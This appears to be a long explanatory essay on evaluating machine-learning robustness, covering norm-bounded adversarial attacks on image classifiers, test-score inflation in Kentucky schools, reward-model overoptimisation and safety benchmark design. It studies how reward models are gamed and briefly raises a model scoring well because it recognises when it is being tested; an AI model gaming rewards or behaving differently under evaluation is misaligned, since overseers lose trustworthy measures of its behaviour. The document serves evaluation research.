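The ℓ∞ training made the network somewhat more robust under the ℓ2 limit but less robust under the ℓ0 limit, which restricts how many pixels an attacker can alter. The attacker had to alter a median of nine pixels to fool the ordinary network and four to fool the ℓ∞-trained one.

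The black-and-white network suggests how a model can do well under the ℓ∞ limit without learning much about digits. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 rarely pushes one past the halfway point, and rounding undoes most of the attacker's changes. Rounding doesn't stop an attacker who may change a few pixels completely. Schott and colleagues conclude that the trained network performs little better than this simple filter and has overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm.

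Robustness can also seem to carry over when the attack under the new limit is weak. The trained network kept 88% accuracy against an ℓ2 version of projected gradient descent, but 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions and no gradients. The network's developers had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for successful attacks, whereas Schott and colleagues found 1.4. An evaluator who changes the threat model therefore has to check for gradient masking as carefully with the new attack as with the old one.

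The size of the limit matters too. Schott and colleagues built their own classifier, which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, a version with black-and-white inputs had 77% accuracy, below the trained network's 88%. At 0.35, it would have ranked well above the trained network, whose developers had optimised it for 0.3. The black-and-white version had 82% accuracy under the ℓ0 limit but only 39% under the ℓ2 limit. The version without the black-and-white step had 80% under ℓ2 and 78% under ℓ0, but 8% under ℓ∞. Neither version withstood all three kinds of change, and Schott and colleagues caution that even the good figures may be too high, because the design prevents an attacker from computing gradients.

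### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to another

Better training might remove such gaps, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that sometimes no training can. Their proof concerns an artificial task in which each example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label with some high probability. Each of d weak features is random noise with a slight lean towards the label:

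$$x_i\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The constant α sets how informative the weak features are together. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

A classifier could rely on the strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker, who may change each feature by up to 0.04, barely moves it, but an ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may total 2, can turn it from +1 to −1. A classifier could instead rely on the sum of the weak features. The ℓ1 attacker can only reduce that sum from 200 to 198, but the ℓ∞ attacker can move every weak feature by 0.04, which turns each average from +0.02 to −0.02 and changes the sign of the sum.

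Combining the two kinds of feature does not help. Suppose a classifier receives an example whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1. This could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack, and the two cases look exactly alike. Whatever answer the classifier gives, it is wrong in one of them. For any classifier, therefore, the error rates under the two attacks satisfy

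$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_\infty+R_1\right)\ge\tfrac{1}{2}$$

when the ℓ∞ limit is 2η and the ℓ1 limit is 2. A classifier that ignored its input and always answered +1 would do equally well. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

The result depends on the assumptions that the weak features are independent, that there is only one strong feature, and that both limits are large enough to reverse the features they target. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated and that their theorem does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. But they suspect that networks learn superficial patterns that share some properties of this artificial data.

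In their experiments, the trade-off was much milder than the total failure in the theorem. Models trained against several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each kind alone. MNIST was an exception: a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together had only about 50% accuracy, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

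### Training against several changes at once

A developer can train against several kinds of change in two simple ways. The first is to attack each training image in every permitted way and train on all the results, which reduces the average error across the attacks. The second is to train only on the altered version of each image with the highest loss, which targets an adversary who picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. The matching test score for this adversary is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

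Maini and colleagues found that both methods could produce a lopsided model, strong against one norm and weak against another, and that the balance varied between datasets. They suspected the attacks used in training. Each one searches only within its own limit, although the adversary may use the whole combined region. They therefore merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent. At step t, it tries one move for each norm p from the same altered image and keeps the most damaging result:

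$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}\big)$$

In this formula, v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm p, and P_p brings the result back within that norm's limit. The attack can therefore start by changing every pixel slightly and then change a few pixels a lot.

On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, this training gave 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the earlier methods. On MNIST it gave 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. An adversary who can choose any of the three norms could still fool the better CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images. The network was also trained against all three norms, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a fourth kind of change.

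An adversary can also mix permitted changes, for example by adding half-strength noise to an image and then rotating it by half the permitted amount. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded changes gives the adversary no advantage over choosing one of them, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved in much the same way. But mixing noise with rotation lowered accuracy further. A good union score therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to combinations of the changes the evaluator tested.

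### Attacks the developer did not foresee

Developers can't train against changes that nobody has thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) mentions online advertisers who altered pixels in their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. Kang, Sun and colleagues created ImageNet-UA to test for this kind of failure, using six attacks that developers are asked not to use in training.

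One attack uses the ℓ1 norm. The other five warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or cover parts of it with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack searches for the most harmful version of its distortion. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and the resulting snow is often lighter but more harmful than heavy random snowfall.

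Kang and colleagues trained 48 models and tested them on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each model's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by a model trained on that attack. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, with limits given on a 0 to 255 scale for each colour value.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score under ℓ∞ attack | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
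|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞ (16) and ℓ2 (4,800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Even the worst adversarially trained model in the table scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the ordinary one, so some robustness carried over. But raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points while the score on unforeseen attacks fell by almost five. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen the model with the limit of 16 without knowing about the loss. Lower accuracy on unaltered images can't be the whole explanation, because the ℓ2 model with a limit of 4,800 had the lowest accuracy in the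 table and still did well on unforeseen attacks.

The ℓ2 training improved results against every unforeseen attack except fog, even though warping and snow have little in common with ℓ2 noise. Adding ℓ∞ training doubled the computation but improved results by 0.2 points, so training on more formulations doesn't automatically give broader robustness.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark in a later version of the 2019 paper. They wrote eighteen new attacks, adapted one existing attack and chose eight of the nineteen for the main score, which is a model's average accuracy under those eight. On the full ImageNet, ℓ2 training again did better than ℓ∞ training. It raised the score of a standard 50-layer network from 1.6% to 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for ℓ∞ training. The advantage may depend on the amount of data. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks on a very large set of generated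 images, the two norms gave almost equal scores, 51.2% and 51.5%.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested methods designed to generalise better. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, limits changes to an image by an estimate of how different the two versions look to a person, computed from the internal activity of an image classifier. This is closer to the requirement, since people want the model to ignore changes that don't alter what they see. On 100 ImageNet classes, it averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty on unstable high-level features raised the average to 29.5%. These gains are small, and the estimate of perceived difference is a proxy that might fail on unfamiliar changes.

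Training against a union of norms appeared to help more, raising the CIFAR-10 average from 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline to 51.1%. But a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary ℓ2 training averaged 45.8% elsewhere in the same paper, so the gain may be closer to five points than thirty.

### Random distortions and chosen ones

To test robustness to natural conditions, such as the fog and snow a car's camera encounters, evaluators often apply randomly generated distortions and measure average accuracy, as in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ImageNet-C results with results on their own attacks. Models that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well when the snow, fog and other effects in these attacks were random. When the attacker optimised those effects, the pattern of results looked more like that under norm-bounded attacks. Tests with random snow and optimised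 snow can therefore measure rather different things, and optimised snow has more in common with optimised pixel noise than its appearance suggests.

Training on random distortions still gives some protection against ones chosen to cause errors. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a 50-layer network's mean unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. The network's ℓ∞ score was only 6.1, so a norm-bounded test would have shown little of this improvement. Pretraining another network on about a billion images raised its mean unforeseen score less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

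Combining methods worked better in the later experiments. On CIFAR-10, a similar method called PixMix averaged 15.0% alone and ℓ∞ training averaged 37.3%, but the two together averaged 45.1%.

### Robustness that has to be renewed

A model's average accuracy across attacks overstates its accuracy under the worst one. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier benchmark by Dai and others, which tested defences designed for multiple or unforeseen attacks on a wide range of changes. The best defence had 3.3% accuracy under its most damaging attack. By that standard, robustness to arbitrary small changes was still almost entirely unsolved in 2024.

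Dai and colleagues doubt that any fixed model will withstand every attack that people later invent. They propose that developers aim for adversarial resilience, which means limiting the damage from a new attack and then recovering quickly. Let K be the set of attacks known before time t′ and K′ the larger set after someone discovers a new one. If L(M, K) is the error rate of model M under the attacks in K, a resilient defence satisfies

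$$L(M_{t'},K)\le\delta_k,\qquad L(M_{t'},K')\le\delta_u,\qquad L(M_{t'+\Delta t},K')\le\delta_k$$

The first condition requires a low error, δ_k, under known attacks. The second allows a higher error, δ_u, when the new attack arrives. The third requires the developer to bring the error back down to δ_k within a short time Δt. Accuracy on unaltered images must stay high throughout. In an easier variant, continual adaptive robustness, the developer learns exactly how each new attack works instead of inferring it from altered images users have submitted.

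This research programme has not demonstrated a solution, and recovery does not help people harmed by the first successful attack. But the approach fits the evidence better than a single permanent claim of robustness, and it requires developers to retest each updated model against the old attacks as well as the new one.

### Is it fair to test outside the threat model?

A developer could object that most of these experiments step outside the threat model, and that under Carlini and colleagues' rule, such attacks do not break a defence. The rule is reasonable, because a claim with no threat model is either impossible to test or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

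The evaluator has to measure each altered image in the norm that the developer named, because an attack designed for another norm may still fall within the limit. Suppose a developer claims that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel by 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of 2.8, which is outside the limit. But if the attack succeeds by changing only 200 pixels by 0.1, the length is about 1.41, and it has broken the defence within the ℓ2 limit.

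When a system fails under a change that really is outside the limit, as with the rotated digits, the narrow claim still holds and only the claim to general robustness fails. The objection restricts what an evaluator may conclude from such a test, but it is no reason to skip the test, which can show that a system has limited practical use.

Anyone using an outside test must also show that the original label still fits the altered image. If snow added to a photo of a dog makes the dog unrecognisable to people, a model's failure to recognise it shouldn't count as an error. Kang and colleagues limited the strength of their attacks partly for this reason, and Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human participants that the distortions used in their main score preserved the content of the images.

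### Is resistance to small pixel changes necessary?

Carlini and colleagues defend narrow tests on the grounds that a model which fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This implies that developers need norm-bounded robustness, even if it isn't enough. The argument is sound whenever the realistic attacker can also make small pixel changes, since having more options can't make an attacker weaker. It is less secure when the attacker can't control individual pixels, for example when they can only put a sticker on a road sign.

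Kaufmann and colleagues appear to contradict it by writing that norm-bounded robustness is "not necessary" for unforeseen robustness. Their evidence includes a large ConvNeXt-V2 network with no adversarial training, which had 0.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 4/255 but averaged 19.2% on the eight unforeseen attacks. The 50-layer network with ℓ∞ training had 38.9% accuracy under the same ℓ∞ attack but averaged only 10.0% on the unforeseen attacks. Ranking models by ℓ∞ accuracy can put them in the wrong order for other attacks.

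This falls short of a counterexample to Carlini and colleagues. A model that averages 19.2% still fails about four times in five, and the same ConvNeXt-V2 network had 0.0% accuracy under the JPEG attack. The comparison also mixes the effects of training method, network size and data, since the ConvNeXt-V2 network was larger and had seen many more images. A smaller ConvNeXt with ℓ∞ training averaged 22.3%. DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, had the highest average at 27.7%, but it also kept some ℓ∞ accuracy (the paper gives two figures, 15.3% and 27.7%). None of these models is robust to unforeseen attacks while having no robustness to small pixel changes. The experiments show that a model can make partial progress on one test without progress on the other, but full robustness may still require both.

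A more serious difficulty is that norm-bounded robustness can be the wrong goal if the limit is too large. The definition assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an experiment that altered MNIST digits by a limited amount so that people would read them as different digits, in which case a model should change its answer too. Models that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with people less often on these images. One classifier built to resist ℓ0 changes gave the new, correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. Some of the altered digits exceeded the limits claimed for particular defences, and the paper doesn't count those as attacks.

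A model needs to resist pixel changes only when they are small enough to leave the image's meaning intact, and no single limit on their size works for every image. Changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another but make no visible difference in another image. If the limit is too high, a developer can raise robust accuracy by training the model to ignore differences that people rely on.

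## When does a gain on a second test show real improvement?

A gain on a second test is good evidence of improvement if whatever inflated the first score is unlikely to have inflated the second. For example, a network that has learned to ignore meaningful changes to a digit may do better under several pixel attacks, so another pixel attack would not expose the problem. Psychologists and education researchers faced this difficulty long before machine learning researchers did, because they also measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety and reading ability.

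### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) note in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire about anxiety partly measures anxiety and partly measures how people fill in questionnaires, so two questionnaires can agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits made by the same method, which is part of discriminant validity.

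As an invented example, suppose researchers score many language models for honesty and politeness, using both human raters and another language model as a judge. They find these correlations:

| Pair of scores | Same trait? | Same method? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty from people, honesty from the judge | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Honesty from the judge, politeness from the judge | No | Yes | 0.7 |
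| Honesty from people, politeness from the judge | No | No | 0.2 |

The judge's honesty scores are closer to its politeness scores than to people's views of honesty, so the 0.6 is less encouraging than it looks on its own. If honest models were simply more polite, the last correlation should be high too. More likely, the judge gives some kind of answer, perhaps a long and fluent one, high marks on everything. If a model's honesty score rises under this judge, the model may only be writing longer answers.

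In *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979), Cook and Campbell warn experimenters about the same problem. They call reliance on one version of a measure "mono-operation bias", since any single version leaves out part of the construct and includes something irrelevant. Using several versions doesn't help much if they all share a method, such as a written questionnaire. They call this "mono-method bias".

### A model with two tests

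A small model shows how much a second test can reveal. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real test. Let V be the true quality of a system, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each test reads V plus an error, also with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$T_1=V+e_1,\qquad T_2=V+e_2$$

All the quantities are normally distributed. The two errors are unrelated to V and have correlation r with each other. Each error includes any lasting quirk of its test that favours some systems over others, so running the same test again would repeat that quirk.

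Suppose a developer tries many systems and selects one that scores 3 on test one. The variance of that score is 2, of which true quality contributes 1, so on average only half of the 3 is quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid T_1=3]=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3=1.5$$

The other 1.5 is error that happened to favour this system. Test two picks up all of the quality but only a fraction r of that error:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_2\mid T_1=3]=1.5+1.5r=1.5(1+r)$$

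| Correlation of the errors, r | Expected true quality | Expected score on test two | Expected drop from test one | Expected true quality if test two also gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |

The first score overstates quality by 1.5 in every row, but the score drops by that full amount on test two only if the errors are independent. The drop is half as large when r is 0.5 and zero when r is 1. The last column gives the estimate of quality after a second score of 3, which is 6/(3 + r). That second score raises the estimate from 1.5 to 2 if the errors are independent and leaves it at 1.5 if they are identical.

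A system can have improved even if its score drops on test two. In the top row, the score falls by half, but the selected system really is 1.5 better than average. Some drop is normal whenever people choose a system for its high score, even if nobody tried to game the test.

Estimating r is hard because nobody observes V. Researchers can measure the correlation between the two scores across many unselected systems, and in this model that correlation is (1 + r)/2. If they find 0.75, r could be 0.5. But two more accurate tests, whose independent errors each have a variance of one third, would also correlate at 0.75. Agreement between tests can come from accuracy or from a shared quirk. Campbell and Fiske's comparison with other traits helps distinguish the two, since a quirk of the method will often affect scores for other traits.

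Adding more tests of the same sort reduces error only up to a limit. If each test has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, the average of an unlimited number of tests still has an error variance of 0.5. The average of two such tests with independent errors is equally accurate.

### When people train for the test

The model describes selection among systems that do not change. For any value of r, the selected system's expected score on test two is at least the average of 0. Training, however, changes the system, and training for a test can raise the score while lowering true quality.

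Education researchers have a useful way of describing how this happens. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) propose a framework for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones. It treats a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning everything that affects the score. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score depends on it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. In a simplified linear form, with w for test weights, v for inference weights and Δp for the change in performance on each element, the two changes are

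$$\Delta T=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta p_k,\qquad \Delta V=\sum_k v_k\,\Delta p_k$$

Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but a test gives algebra 90% of the marks. Teachers move lessons from geometry to algebra, and pupils improve by 10 points in algebra but lose 12 in geometry. The test score rises by 7.8 points, although overall mathematical ability, with the two subjects weighted equally, has fallen by 1 point. A second test that gives algebra 80% of the marks would show a gain of 5.6 points and seem to confirm the improvement, while a test that weights the subjects equally would show the loss.

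Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, calls such a shift of effort "reallocation" and distinguishes it from "coaching", in which pupils learn incidental features of the test. In New York, for example, four of the five questions that tested scientific notation over four years asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers written as powers of ten. A pupil could learn to choose the number with the biggest raised digit without knowing what an exponent is. The same trick would work on a second test with the same kind of question. Koretz cites an experiment by Morley and others in which people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions with similar content but a less similar presentation.

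Training can also change how closely a test correlates with what it is meant to measure. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests, that widespread use of a test tends to reduce this correlation because teachers begin to aim at the test itself. Researchers therefore can't use a correlation measured before anyone trained for the test to show that later gains are real. They have to compare gains made under pressure on that test with gains on a test that nobody had reason to prepare for.

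### Kentucky's school tests

The clearest comparison of this kind comes from Kentucky. In the early 1990s, the state introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), a testing programme with rewards and sanctions for schools. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with much lower stakes. The legislature required the KIRIS tests to reflect NAEP's frameworks, so gains on the two should have been similar.

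In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but not at all on NAEP. A real gain of that size would have put the average pupil above about 77% of earlier pupils. In RAND's 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron examined whether the state test gains were real learning or inflation. They reported that after three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

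Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*, reports that Koretz told a policy forum that NAEP had shown the reading gains to be "bogus". That word would be too strong for mathematics, where NAEP scores also rose. Taken at face value, the NAEP figures suggest that about a quarter of the mathematics gain was real. This estimate could be too high if some of the coaching for the state test also helped pupils on NAEP, or too low if pupils learned valuable mathematics that NAEP didn't cover.

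The main objection to the Kentucky evidence is that two tests never cover exactly the same content, so a school that teaches what its state requires may improve on the state test without gaming anything. Koretz accepts that most studies can't separate this explanation from inflation. He argues only that a large enough difference makes inflation likely when two tests are meant to support similar conclusions. Because the Kentucky tests had common frameworks, different content is a weak explanation for a gap of three quarters of a standard deviation, though it could explain part of it.

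Other evidence supports the inflation explanation without relying on NAEP. Koretz cites research by Jennings and Bearak that found larger gains on questions about material that had carried more weight in earlier tests. He also cites a 1991 randomised experiment in which he and others found that, four years after a district changed its tests, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half an academic year. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the formal sanctions that later became common.

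Koretz also questions whether a match between the test and the state's standards answers the objection. In Education Week (2008), he argues that scores on even a perfectly aligned test become inflated if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from them. His 2015 paper gives the example of an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires entry-level staff from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, and expects the same mathematics from all of them, whatever their local standards. A test of other content can refute the claim that pupils are better at mathematics, but not the claim that they have only mastered the state's standards. Developers who defend a claim of robustness by pointing to a narrow threat model must likewise choose between claiming robustness only within that threat model and making a broader claim that other tests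 can refute.

NAEP results can also be wrong. Lauress Wise examined a later rise in Kentucky's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded from the results rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. Most of those excluded were pupils with disabilities, so the average might have risen because weaker readers were missing. Wise used state test results to estimate the effect and, according to Hoff (1999) in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's pupils may well have become better readers after 1994, but this doesn't show that the earlier gains were real, since they had not appeared on NAEP.

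Kentucky is also an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state and NAEP trends in reading and mathematics across the United States from 2009 to 2024, leaving out state tests that had changed and the period around the pandemic. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years, a fifteenth of the gap in Kentucky's reading results. The paper lists both inflation and real differences in content as possible causes.

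They also found that NAEP's own two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.49, so about half of the variation in these trends between states is error. A modest disagreement between the state and NAEP trends in one state may therefore be only random error. Their estimates of the true correlation between state and NAEP trends range from 0.47 to 0.9, depending on the years and on how much error they assume in the state figures. State results are biased upward, but they can still help estimate NAEP's true trend because they come from nearly all pupils and so contain less random error.

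### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers of language models optimise against a test more directly than schools do. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. If they push this too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. One remedy is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models, and favour answers that all of them rate highly. This is less likely to work the more the models' errors overlap.

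Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea using a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences and combined them conservatively, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed. When they sampled many answers from a language model and kept the one with the best combined score, these rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the true score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

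The large model's preferences are only a substitute for human preferences. If it and the smaller models all overrate some type of answer, that shared error counts as true quality in the experiment. The result shows that ensembles can remove errors that differ between the smaller models, but not that they can remove errors common to reward models in general.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied such common errors in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a language model was trained against them. Training against one reward model often failed to improve the language model's score under another reward model trained on the same data. They then built two kinds of ensemble. In one, the reward models shared their pretraining (the long initial training on general text) and differed only in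 the random seed for the final stage. In the other, they also had separate pretraining runs. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and those with separate pretraining did best, as one would expect if their errors overlapped less.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, for instance, it wrote more and more of its answers as lists, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this. All the members had been trained on human preference data with the same pattern, so changing the random seed could not remove it.

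Later work has the same limitation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the internal parameters of several reward models into one. In the paper's own evaluation, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. But Ramé and colleagues caution that if every original reward model relies on length, the average will probably do so too. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

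### How current benchmarks compare

Reviews of language-model benchmarks suggest that researchers rarely have the evidence to say what a gain means. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader can't easily tell a small gain from chance. Bean and colleagues also found that many benchmarks are meant to measure concepts with disputed definitions.

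Another weakness of safety benchmarks is that many share a method. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and describe their counts as indicative.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined data | 186 |
| Covers only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail results | 166 |
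| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 79 |
| States which risks it covers | 72 |

Yu and colleagues don't report how often these features occur together, but their totals imply that at least 75 of the 210 combine fixed data, pass-or-fail scoring and single-turn exchanges. If a developer's model improves on two of those 75, the gain may reflect better handling of isolated, familiar-looking requests and be weak evidence of improvement in long conversations. A model could also do well on both because it recognises when it is being tested.

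Yu and colleagues suggest connecting scores to real use by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After adjusting for how often each kind occurs in a collection of real conversations, they estimate about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm requests and 7 for hateful or toxic ones. These estimates help a developer decide which problem to work on, but they aren't a second measurement, because any error in the refusal rate carries over into them.

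Their own example benchmark comes closer to testing one requirement in several formulations. It examines how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, who may mention a risk directly, hint at it, present it as fiction or reveal it gradually over a conversation. A chatbot that has only learned to react to explicit words would probably do worse on the hints. But a single language model grades all the answers, and it agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of a sample of 30. Most disagreements occurred when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal wording. The grader may therefore be least reliable on the indirect cases, and its errors could affect all four formulations.

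## Which formulations should be tested, and which kept from the developer?

An evaluator should choose formulations that a system could fail for different reasons, because otherwise the tests may share a flaw. The evaluator should also withhold some formulations from the developer, who may otherwise adapt the system to all of them.

### Covering the requirement

The evaluator should start from the requirement when choosing tests. Suppose a website wants a classifier to recognise banned photographs even after someone has edited them to get past it. The evaluator can list the edits that person might make, such as adding faint noise, warping the picture, shifting its colours or covering part of it with a sticker. Each kind of edit becomes a formulation, with a limit that keeps the photograph recognisable. Ten versions of faint noise would add little, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave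 against near-identical attacks.

No list of tests is complete. In their survey, Roth and colleagues discuss HateCheck, a suite of tests for hate-speech detectors that covers 29 behaviours, including detecting slurs and correctly handling posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Its developers warn that a good score only shows that a detector has no weakness in the cases tested. The score doesn't measure performance in other languages or on groups outside the suite, so an evaluator should publish what the list leaves out as well as what it contains.

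### Finding redundant tests

The simplest way to find redundant tests is to run them all on many existing models. If the models that do well on one test are nearly always the ones that do well on another, the second adds little information about those models.

The correlation between scores on two formulations may disappear once people train for one of them, as Lindquist warned about school tests. Suppose larger networks are better at recognising both blurred photographs and partly covered ones. The two scores will then correlate strongly across large and small networks. Training on blurred photographs raises the first score but may do nothing for the second, because the correlation came from the networks' size, which the training doesn't change.

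Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure what happens after training instead. They study corruptions, which are random distortions such as blur and noise, and define a model's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. To compare corruptions c₁ and c₂, they train three copies of one network. Copy m₁ also sees images with c₁, copy m₂ also sees images with c₂, and a standard copy s sees only clean images. The overlapping score is

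$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the robustness gained by training on the other corruption, divided by the robustness gained by training on the tested one. Suppose training on noise raises robustness to noise from 0.5 to 0.9, while training on blur raises it to 0.7. The fraction for noise is then 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the fraction for blur is 0.4, the overlapping score is the average of the two, 0.45. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other, and a score of 0 means that training on one gives, on average, no added robustness to the other.

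Laugros and colleagues computed these scores for the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C. The noises, blurs and other corruptions that damage fine texture overlapped heavily, so the benchmark's average gives them a lot of weight. They also found two corruptions that overlapped with none of the fifteen. One covers the edges of the image with a plain border, and the other covers a random square. The table shows how four networks designed or known to be robust did on all seventeen. The figures are error rates relative to an older network, AlexNet, so lower is better.

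| Network | Eight heavily overlapping corruptions | The other seven | Border | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Trained on restyled images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Trained on adversarial noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

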